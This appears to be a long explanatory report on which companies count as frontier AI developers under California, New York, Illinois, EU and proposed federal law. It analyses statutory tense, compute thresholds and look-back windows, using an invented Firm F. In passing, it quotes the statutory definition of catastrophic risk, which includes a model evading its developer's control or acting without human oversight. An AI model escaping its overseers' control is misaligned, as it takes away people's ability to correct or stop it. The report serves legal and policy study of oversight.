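# Who Counts as a Frontier AI Developer, and for How Long: Scope Triggers and Look-Back Windows in Regulation

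## What decides who is a regulated AI developer, and for how long

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws, and members of the US Congress have introduced a bill for a national one. Under the American texts, whether a company is covered depends mostly on whether it has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing and whether it is large. Both facts describe a company at a particular time, but training finishes, revenue rises and falls, and a company may leave the business while its model stays in use or in storage. A law on AI developers therefore needs, or at least implies, a rule for when a company stops being one.

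### Models, training and computing

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is nonsense. In training, a computer gives the model a piece of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the actual word, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. Later rounds adjust the same weights further, either on smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs that score well (reinforcement learning). The weights no longer change after training, and the company has them in a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

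Legislators measure the scale of training by the number of operations, or individual additions and multiplications, that the computers perform. The threshold in the American texts is 10^26 operations. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 20,000 such chips working together would take about two months. The measure is practical because a developer can estimate the count before training begins, and nobody has to judge what the finished model can do.

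To fall under these laws, a model must be a foundation model as well as exceed the computing threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A program that only reads mammograms would not qualify, however much computing went into it. A foundation model above the threshold is a frontier model, and a person who trains one, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A developer that also meets a size test is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

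The three state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes selling access over the internet and publishing the weights. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for development or testing does not count, and Illinois adds research to that exception. A company can therefore train a frontier model and use it heavily among its own staff without deploying it. The laws still cover that company, because training the model makes it a frontier developer. They also require large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

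The size tests include the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, whether directly or through other companies. An AI laboratory with no sales, owned by a group that takes in $2 billion a year, is therefore treated as having $2 billion in annual revenue. Without this rule, a parent could keep its laboratory below the threshold by holding it as a separate company with little revenue. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the proposed national law, mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it might exclude a parent that owns its laboratory directly, which looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate choice.

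### Why a finished model can still do harm

The danger from a model does not end when its developer shuts down the training cluster. The weights do not wear out, they are easy to copy, and answering a question with them takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training. Customers may keep using the model through the developer's own service. A thief may steal the file and run it elsewhere, without the developer's filters and monitoring. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

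All three state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Because the definition includes storage, a company that only keeps the model file can still be a source of the risk these laws address.

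The state laws and the FRONTIER Act differ on the theft of a dormant model's weights. Under the state laws, a developer must report unauthorized access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so under the bill access alone would be an incident, even at a company that had stopped training years before.

A reasonable counterargument is that a model nobody improves falls behind, and once newer models can do everything it can, an attacker gains little by stealing it. The definitions make almost no allowance for this. They exclude risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, so an answer that newer models would also give still counts against the old one. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature expresses a wish to avoid "burdening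 smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also warns that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and it calls for further legislation. Both concerns apply to a company that has stopped training but kept its model.

### The laws and their dates

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it takes effect for frontier developers. Its definitions may change, because the state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the meaning of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency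 in Frontier AI Act* page, which invited public comment until June 2026, the department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple it is to determine this, and whether outsiders can verify it. These tests are also useful for rules about time. For example, outsiders may well know that a company once trained a very large model, but a private company's revenue in a given year is much harder to check.

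New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the first version's operative article and replaced it with one that follows California's definitions almost word for word. The act covers only frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November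 that registration had opened, with a deadline of 1 January.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law based on the same core template, with a compulsory outside audit as its most notable addition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some obligations start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file yearly disclosure statements from the start of 2027. They must publish and follow a risk framework from the start of 2028, and hire an independent auditor every year from that date or from 90 days after they first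 qualify as large, whichever is later.

The European Union's AI Act, which binds companies in all member states, has been in force since August 2024. Its rules for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers under them since 2 August 2026. These rules are triggered mainly by placing a model on the European market, so the passage of time affects them differently from the American laws.

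The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It is part of a wider package that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the Great American AI Act framework. The House sent the bill the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no further action as of 9 September 2026. The duties to publish a risk framework and to undergo audits would start no earlier than a year after enactment. The bill treats size and time differently from the states. It has a large and a very large tier, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)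 explains that each higher tier carries all the duties of the tiers below. Both tiers depend on spending as well as revenue, measured over 36 months.

### Four ways in which time enters

California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model or initiated its training, while Illinois uses the present tense. The California and New York wording bases status on a past act and sets no end date, so a developer that has trained one frontier model still meets that part of the definition decades later, whatever it has done since.

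A look-back window, by contrast, counts only what happened within a set recent period, so someone's status can change because time passes. For example, when a car insurer asks about accidents in the last five years, a driver can leave out an accident once it is five years old, without applying to anyone. The state laws measure revenue over the preceding calendar year.

Under an exit rule, a company stays regulated until a specified event ends its status. The event may be a notice from the company, a decision by the regulator, or a stated period below some lower threshold. Gym memberships typically work this way, so a member who stops going still owes the monthly fee until they give notice. Similarly, an exit rule can leave a company regulated long after the reason has gone if nobody takes the required step, but it does give everyone a clear date for when the status ended.

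Tail duties continue after the activity or status that created them ends. A shopkeeper who closes the shop no longer has to charge sales tax or renew a trading license, but must still keep the tax records for some years. Illinois's audit rules impose a small tail duty by requiring a large developer to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

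Look-back windows and tail duties can both keep a company under regulation because of its past activity, but they differ in how many duties continue. While a window still includes enough past revenue or spending, the company keeps its full regulated status and must meet every duty attached to it, including any that make little sense for a business that no longer trains models. Under a tail duty, the company may no longer have that status and must meet only the duties the law singles out to continue. A legislature that wants stolen weights reported for ten years after training ends could use a very long window or a ten-year tail, but the window would also keep the audits and annual reviews in force.

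Most of these laws combine several of the devices. In California, a company counts as a large frontier developer only if it meets one test based on a past act and another based on last year's revenue. It can therefore fail the revenue test one year and pass it the next without training anything in between.

### Firm F, an invented example

Firm F is a hypothetical company used to apply each of the AI laws to the same facts, so that differences in the result come from the laws. It spends $100 million a month on AI development from January 2024 to December 2026, a total of $3.6 billion. During 2026 it trains one model, using 2×10^26 operations. It permanently stops all training on 31 December 2026. It keeps selling access to the model until 30 June 2028, then closes the service and keeps the weights in storage.

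| Year | AI development spending | Revenue | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.2 billion | not specified | not yet trained |
| 2025 | $1.2 billion | not specified | not yet trained |
| 2026 | $1.2 billion | $800 million | trained with 2×10^26 operations; all training stops on 31 December |
| 2027 | none | $400 million | on sale |
| 2028 | none | $300 million | on sale until 30 June, then in storage |

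For simplicity, the comparison assumes that Firm F has no affiliates and offers its model in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. It also assumes that Firm F spends nothing on development after 2026. This is slightly unrealistic, because a real company would spend something on guarding the weights, and the FRONTIER Act counts security spending as AI-related development expenditure.

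## The act of training, and whether the status it creates ever ends

On 1 January 2027, Firm F is selling a finished model and does not plan to train another. Whether it is a frontier developer on that day depends on how each legislature described training, especially the verb's tense.

### The four definitions

The California definition, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, is identical to the one in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apart from a cross-reference. The proposed federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), keeps their past tense but omits their words about intention. Illinois differs from California and New York on both points. The engrossed bill, an earlier official print from the Illinois General Assembly, uses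 the present tense, and the legislature enacted that wording unchanged as Public Act 104-0538.

| Law | Who | The act | The computing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | "a person" | "has trained, or initiated the training of" | the person "has used, or intends to use" enough to meet the threshold |
| Illinois | "a person" | "trains, or initiates the training of" | "using computing power that meets" the threshold |
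| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" | "has trained, or initiated the training of" | "using a quantity of computing power that meets" the threshold |

None of the four texts has a clause that ends the status. A company cannot end it by filing a notice that it has stopped training, and it does not expire after a period of inactivity. New York and Illinois both require an agency to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but neither law specifies how a developer is removed from the list.

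### "Has trained"

Read literally, this wording never expires: even selling the model or deleting every copy would not undo a completed run.

The US Supreme Court read similar wording this way in Barrett v. United States (1976). A federal statute barred convicted felons from receiving a gun that "has been shipped or transported" across state lines. Barrett had bought his revolver from a local dealer in Kentucky after its shipment from another state had ended. The Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that the present perfect tense refers to a completed act.

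A company would have only a weak argument that "has trained" means "has been training". English also uses the present perfect for things still going on, as in "she has lived here since May", but training a model is a task with an end, and the neighboring verb, "initiated", can only refer to something already done.

The federal bill also requires that the entity be currently "operating" in commerce, so a company that had wound up its business might not be covered. But American courts read "commerce" broadly, and a company that paid another firm to store the weights would probably still be covered.

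New York's act may contain an exit, though apparently not by design. It covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, which leaves out models that are merely stored there. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies this limit as a difference from California. Suppose Firm F trained its model outside New York and closes the service on 30 June 2028. If no customer runs a copy in the state after that, the model is no longer deployed or operating there. Firm F would still meet the definition of a frontier developer, but the act would not apply to its model. A model trained in New York is a harder case, because "are developed" could mean either "are being developed" or "were developed".

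### "Trains"

The Illinois verb has at least three possible meanings. It could refer to a training run in progress. It could describe a line of work, as when someone off duty still "drives a taxi" for a living, though not after retiring. Or it could refer to a single act, finished or not, as in criminal law, where a statute about "a person who steals" still applies once the theft is over.

A court would very likely reject the idea that only a training run in progress counts. The Illinois act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model does not strictly qualify until the count passes that figure. If only a run in progress counted, Firm F would be a frontier developer only for the second half of its run. The act also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Companies normally deploy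 after training ends, so under this reading the duty would apply to hardly anyone.

The practical choice is between the other two meanings of "trains." If the word describes a line of work, a company stays covered between training runs but not after it stops training for good. If one act of training is enough, the status never ends, and Illinois's definition is close to California's.

A Clean Water Act case gives some support to the line-of-work meaning. The act lets citizens sue a polluter "alleged to be in violation" of a permit. In Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation (1987), the Supreme Court held that this present-tense wording excluded violations wholly in the past but covered intermittent ones that were likely to recur. On the same approach, the Illinois law would cover a developer between models and stop covering it once another training run was no longer a realistic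 prospect. But "to be in violation" describes a continuing state more plainly than "trains" does.

### Carr v. United States and the rules on tense

The leading Supreme Court decision on the present tense in statutes is Carr v. United States (2010). Thomas Carr, a convicted sex offender, moved from Alabama to Indiana in late 2004 or early 2005 and did not register there. In 2006 Congress made it a federal crime for a person who is subject to a new registration law and "travels in interstate or foreign commerce" to knowingly fail to register. Carr was still unregistered when he came to the attention of the police in 2007. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute did not apply to him because he had completed his journey before it took effect.

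Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion relied partly on the Dictionary Act, the federal statute on how to read other federal statutes. Under that Act, words in the present tense include the future as well as the present, unless the context indicates otherwise. The majority inferred that the present tense generally does not include the past. It also pointed out that Congress had used a past form of the verb in other statutes when it wanted to cover earlier events.

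Firm F's position is close to Carr's. Carr's failure to register continued after the law began, just as any failure by Firm F to comply with the Illinois act would happen in 2027 or later. Carr escaped liability because he had completed the act described in the present tense before the law began. Firm F's only run also ends before the Illinois act takes effect, on 31 December 2026, one day earlier.

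Carr would be much less useful to a company that trained a model in 2027 and then stopped. The Court did not require the offender to be travelling when he failed to register. The statute covered someone who moved in 2007 and was still unregistered in 2008, even though the journey was long over. The decision therefore helps establish the earliest act that counts, but not when the status ends.

State courts are free to disagree with Carr when they interpret state laws, and states have their own rules on tense. Illinois's AI law uses "trains", and the state's Statute on Statutes provides that words in the present tense include the future, without mentioning the past. That rule does not apply where it would conflict with the legislature's manifest intent. In California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53, the present tense includes the past as well as the future, which would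 have supported counting past training runs if SB 53 had used "trains".

Justice Alito's dissent in Carr argued that modern drafting manuals tell drafters to use the present tense as a matter of style, so the choice reveals little about timing. The same may be true in Illinois, where someone could have edited California's "has trained" for style without meaning to change who was covered. But the Illinois drafters used the past tense elsewhere in the same definitions: a frontier model "was trained", and a large developer "had" revenue in the preceding calendar year. They also had California's wording as a template and did not follow it. A deliberate change is therefore plausible, but the act contains no explanation of one, and it would be odd to create the only way for a developer to lose its status under the three state laws without explaining it.

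### What the laws are for

The purpose of the state laws suggests that the status should outlast training. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, use and deployment, which can all continue for years after a model is trained. Under the Illinois disclosure rule, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current filing, which suggests that a company can be a frontier developer while it is only operating a model it built earlier.

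The Supreme Court has used this kind of argument to extend a status past the activity that created it. In Robinson v. Shell Oil (1997), it held that "employees" in a civil rights statute included former employees. The Court found the word ambiguous on its own, but reasoned that other parts of the statute made sense only if people kept its protection after losing their jobs, and that an employer could otherwise fire someone first and then punish them for complaining.

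The argument does not carry over completely. If the Illinois act covers only companies in the business of training, its rules on storage and deployment still apply to active developers, who also store and deploy models. This narrower reading leaves the act workable but creates a gap for companies that have quit while their models remain in use, and a court may decide that closing the gap is the legislature's job. The state's best argument for covering a company that has quit but still sells a frontier model in Illinois is probably the act's purpose, because a model does not become safer when its developer leaves the business.

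### Who could settle the question

No court or agency appears to have ruled on when the status ends. Only California's law is in force, and it is less than a year old.

An early answer is most likely to come from New York, where the act authorizes an office within the Department of Financial Services to adopt implementing rules. EconoTimes identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The office is still very small, having made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. It could issue a rule on when a dormant company may stop renewing its disclosure statement, but it would have more trouble interpreting "has trained" to mean "is training".

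An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced it, so any rule ending a developer's covered status would need a new statute.

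The Illinois act has no general rulemaking clause, so the meaning of "trains" might first come up in enforcement. The state's emergency management agency could seek the $1,000-a-day penalty from a company that had not filed a disclosure statement, or the attorney general could sue over a missing document. In either case, the state would have to act against a company that says it has stopped developing frontier models.

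Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could lose this status indirectly if the computing threshold rose. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold by regulation and requires a review at least every two years. If the threshold rose above 2×10^26 operations, Firm F would no longer have trained a "frontier model" under the bill. The change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to obligations arising from then on, so it would not excuse earlier breaches. It would release every company whose largest model was that size, whether or not the company had stopped training.

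### Beginning a run, and abandoning one

Under the words "initiated the training of", frontier developer status starts when a training run begins rather than when it ends. On their own, these words are hard to apply, because no model that "was trained" above the threshold exists on the first day. California and New York solve this by adding "intends to use", so a company that starts a run planned for 2×10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the outset.

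The compute a developer intends to use is harder to check than the compute it has already used. Its hardware reservations, budget and training settings would be good evidence, but they are usually confidential, and a developer can extend a run it first planned to keep just under the threshold. An earlier print of the New York Senate bill (S. 6953-A) had a separate requirement for planned runs. Anyone who "sets out to train" a model that would make them a large developer "if completed as planned" would have had to write a safety protocol and send a copy to the state before training began. The replacement text dropped this requirement.

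Suppose a company plans a run of 3×10^26 operations but abandons it after 4×10^25 because the model is not improving. Under California and New York law, it has still "initiated" the training. But the laws also require that it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and once it abandons the run, it meets neither part of that condition. The better view is that the status ends at that point. A court could instead look only at what the company intended when training began, but this would leave the company bound indefinitely by a model smaller than those of competitors the law never covered. If the company has only paused the run and means to resume it, it keeps the status because it still intends to use the required computing power.

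The FRONTIER Act handles this case less well because it does not mention intention. If only operations actually performed count, the company with the abandoned run never becomes a frontier developer, but neither does any other company until its run passes the threshold, so the word "initiated" adds almost nothing. If planned operations count, the word matters more, but "has initiated" stays true after the company gives up, and the bill has no later condition that would end the status. The Illinois text is equally unclear about when the status begins, but its present-tense verb makes it easier to tell when the status ends, since a company that has dropped a run no longer "initiates" anything.

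### Sales, mergers, joint training and hosting

All four definitions attach the status to whoever did the training, and none mentions a buyer. If Firm F sold its weights, including every copy, to a hosting company, Firm F would still be the one that had "trained" a frontier model. The buyer could become a frontier developer by training the model further, depending on how the operations are counted. If it only ran the model, it would have the source of the risk without being a frontier developer.

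The difficulty arises in incident reporting, because each state law requires a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models". After the sale, Firm F could say that the model is no longer its own. A regulator could reply that "its" refers to the models a company made, and could cite the definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer". Nobody has to report an incident if Firm F is right, whereas the regulator's reading puts the duty on a company that may have no way of learning about one.

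Under an earlier print of New York's bill, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient "shall be considered the large developer". A seller that kept even a license would not have passed the status on. The print did not expressly release the seller, although "the large developer" suggests that the buyer would replace the seller. The replacement text has no such clause. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor had objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The transfer clause was among the more specific parts of the earlier print, so its removal looks like a side effect of adopting California's text.

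Only a filing requirement remains in New York and Illinois. A large developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the frontier model changes. A privately held developer must also name anyone who owned 5 percent or more of it "or its predecessors" in the previous five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows those words in the codified New York text. The legislatures evidently expected models and companies to change hands, but these provisions only require developers to tell the state who the owners are.

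The penalty clauses in the same sections are broader, applying if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure. A regulator could try to use them against a buyer or a host. But neither act defines a large frontier model, and the clauses penalize the lack of a disclosure "as required by" the section, which requires one only from large frontier developers.

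If an investor buys all of Firm F's shares, Firm F is still the same legal person with the same history. The investor becomes an affiliate, so its revenue counts in the size test. It does not become a frontier developer, because the definitions do not attribute one affiliate's training to another.

In a merger, Firm F may cease to exist as a separate company. The AI laws do not cover this, but ordinary corporate law helps. Under Delaware's corporation statute, for example, the surviving company takes on the debts, liabilities and duties of the companies that merged into it. A court would probably treat the survivor as having trained the model, though strictly a past act is not a debt or a duty. A buyer of only a company's assets does not normally take on its liabilities unless the buyer agreed to, the deal was a merger in substance, the buyer was a mere continuation of the seller, or the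 sale was fraudulent. These exceptions would cover some sham transfers of weights, but not an honest sale to an unrelated company. If Firm F instead dissolved and a liquidator sold the weights, there might be no frontier developer left.

When laboratories train a model jointly, more than one could count as its developer. New York and Illinois define "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". Two laboratories that each contributed 6×10^25 operations to one model would therefore pass the threshold together, and could not avoid the law by pointing to their separate shares. The definition does not settle whether each laboratory becomes a frontier developer or only the two as a group, or who remains bound when the venture breaks up. California's list of definitions does not include "person", and the federal bill does not define "entity", so courts would have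 even more to decide under either.

A company that only hosts someone else's model, such as a cloud provider selling access to downloaded weights, has not trained anything, so it is outside all four definitions. Its hosting can still affect the original developer, because a model that a host runs in New York is "operating" there. Firm F's model could therefore remain within the New York act after Firm F closed its own service, if a host still ran the model in the state.

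### Firm F on 1 January 2027

In California, Firm F became a frontier developer when it began its run in 2026, because it intended to use more than 10^26 operations. It remains one after it stops training on 31 December. New York's act takes effect the next day and also covers Firm F, because the model is on sale in the state and "has trained" includes runs that finished before the act took effect. The FRONTIER Act's definition would also cover Firm F if the act were in force.

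Firm F's status in Illinois is uncertain. The present tense of "trains" favors it under every reading except one in which a single training run counts whenever it happened, because Firm F is not training, has permanently left that work, and finished its only run before the act took effect. But it is selling a frontier model to people in Illinois, which is one of the activities the act was written to address. Firm F's lawyers could reasonably tell it that it is not a frontier developer there. They would probably also tell it to file the disclosure statement, because its 2026 revenue would make it a large developer if they were wrong. If the run had finished a week later, Firm F would lose most of its support from Carr and have to rely on the argument that "trains" describes a business it has left.

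## The computing threshold: what is counted and which models fall below it

A company that "has trained" a large model is a frontier developer only if the model took more than 10^26 operations in total. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces and New York copied, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". A model that is below the threshold when it goes on sale can therefore cross it later.

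### When a growing model crosses the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and then keeps improving it.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, March 2027 | 8×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| Fine-tuning, May 2027 | 1×10^24 | 8.1×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, June 2027; on sale from July | 1.4×10^25 | 9.5×10^25 |
| More reinforcement learning, March 2028 | 1.2×10^25 | 1.07×10^26 |

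The total passes 10^26 about two-fifths of the way through the last round. In California and New York, the company can become a frontier developer well before that, because its status depends partly on how much computing it "intends to use". If the company planned all four stages from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of the original run. If it decided on the last round only in February 2028, it became one no later than the start of that round in March. A regulator could argue for February, since the company had already begun training the model and now intended to use enough computing. The definitions in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act omit intention, so the easiest date to defend under them is the day the total passes the threshold.

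The version on sale since July 2027 stays below the threshold because the last round of training produced a new set of weights without changing the old ones. The company could sell both versions and owe a transparency report for only the new one.

Suppose instead that the company makes three specialized versions of its 8×10^25 model and spends 1×10^25 operations on each. It has used 1.1×10^26 operations in total, but each version took only 9×10^25, including the original training. Because the definition refers to "a foundation model", the better reading is that each model's count includes only the operations used to produce it, so none of the three qualifies.

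A company that extends an old set of weights therefore carries the whole count forward, while one that starts again from random weights goes back to zero. Extending old weights is probably common. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov infers from published training curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic are likely doing it.

### Operations that may or may not count

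Engineers often estimate the count as six operations per weight for each piece of text: two to calculate the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights and 27 trillion pieces of training text takes about 8.1×10^25 operations. To save memory, however, developers can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, which can raise the six operations to eight. Training the same model then takes about 1.08×10^26 operations. The definition refers to training a model "using" computing power, which favors the higher figure, but a developer that relied on the usual formula would conclude that the law did not apply.

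The word "operation" is also open to some argument. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, counts that step as two operations, in line with how the industry normally reports chip performance. If Firm F counted it as one, its 2×10^26 operations would become exactly 10^26, which is not "greater than" the threshold. A regulator could make a good case against that count by citing the industry convention, but California's definition does not include it.

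Epoch also doesn't adjust for numerical precision, and neither does California's definition. Chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers. Nesov puts the gain from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers at about twofold on older Nvidia chips and 4.4-fold on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Two companies could therefore rent the same machines for the same two months and fall on opposite sides of the threshold because they used different precision.

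Before a large run, developers train many small models to find out which settings work. These experiments use a lot of computing, but they appear to fall outside the definition, which covers "the original training run". Failed runs are harder to classify. If a company abandons a run and starts over with fresh weights, the abandoned operations probably do not count toward the final model's total, because they contributed nothing to it. But engineers also rewind a run that has gone wrong to an earlier saved copy and continue from there. On a literal reading, the discarded computing counts because it was part of the original run.

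Whether the computing used to generate training material counts may depend on when the material is generated. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write many attempted answers for a program to score. This writing can take much of the computing, and it presumably counts as part of the training. A developer could instead have an older model write the attempts in advance, then fine-tune on the good ones. California's definition does not mention computing used before training to produce such synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written. A recital to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose computing counts.

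### Distillation and New York's first text

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with far less computing. An early New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act (S. 6953-A) defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, or one that its developer had produced "by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model. The print set no separate computing threshold for the distilled model.

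That print would mostly have affected large laboratories. Its duties applied to large developers, and a developer counted as large only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $10 million distilling a rival's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties. A laboratory that had trained one very large model, however, would have needed a safety protocol covering the small, cheap versions it distilled from that model.

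The March 2026 amendment replaced the earlier definition with California's, which has no distillation clause. A distilled model is now covered only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. The larger model's operations should not count toward that total, because the developer is training new weights, not modifying the "preceding" model. They might count if the developer made the small model by cutting parts out of the large one and training what was left.

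Dropping the clause left a gap, since a distilled model may be nearly as dangerous as its source and much cheaper to run. But the clause would have been hard to apply. It covered any use of a larger model's output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities", and the print set no test of similarity. A lot of text online now comes from large models, so a developer could also train on their output without meaning to.

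### Training another company's model further

Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, and an unrelated company downloads them and adds 2×10^25, for a total of 1.1×10^26. If the count includes the original run regardless of who performed it, the result is a frontier model. But in California and New York a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company meets that definition. The model would have no frontier developer, so nobody would have to report an incident involving it.

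The same wording excludes the many businesses that make small adjustments to someone else's frontier model. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records does not become a frontier developer, because it adds very little computing. In the EU, by contrast, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider once the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

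### How many models are above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that a median of 81 released models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148. In April 2025, two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 operations and about 30 exceeded 10^25, according to the estimates they used.

They first projected the world's total AI computing, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They then assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training share among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models at least a tenth the size of the largest accounted for about 90 percent of training computing.

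The forecast counts models, and one company may have a dozen of them. It also includes models that are released only in places such as China and may never come under an American law. But Epoch's database omits many less prominent models, and the forecast leaves out models that other companies have modified, so the true number of models could be higher.

A disclosure from Anthropic on 4 December 2026 weakens the link between this count and the most capable models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN attributes a similar statement to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article that Anthropic published the same day. The forum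 post adds that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it is close to what California's definition counts. Nesov thinks the company's largest models probably exceeded the threshold, which would still make Anthropic a frontier developer.

The forecast could still be right despite the disclosure, because it covers all developers and runs for two more years. Other companies seem to be training on a larger scale. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4×10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest in Epoch's database. But that is an outside estimate, and Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated the computing behind its models. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure. If other developers become as efficient as Anthropic says it is,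 the lower half of Kumar and Manning's range looks more likely than the upper half.

### A covered company with uncovered models

A company might train a model with 1.5×10^26 operations in 2025 and then, using more efficient methods, a better one with 6×10^25 in 2026. In California, it would be a frontier developer because of the 2025 model. If it is also large, it must publish a risk framework, but only for its frontier models. It does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the 2026 model. If it loses control of the 2026 model and the model injures someone, it does not have to report the incident, because the reporting duty covers only frontier models.

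The company would have to keep managing the catastrophic risks of a model that few people still use, but would have no such duty for its most capable product. A sensible company would voluntarily cover both models in its framework. A new competitor that had trained only efficient models would have no duties at all, even if its models were just as capable.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. He also said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible than the advice companies usually give about their own regulation.

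### Who may move the line

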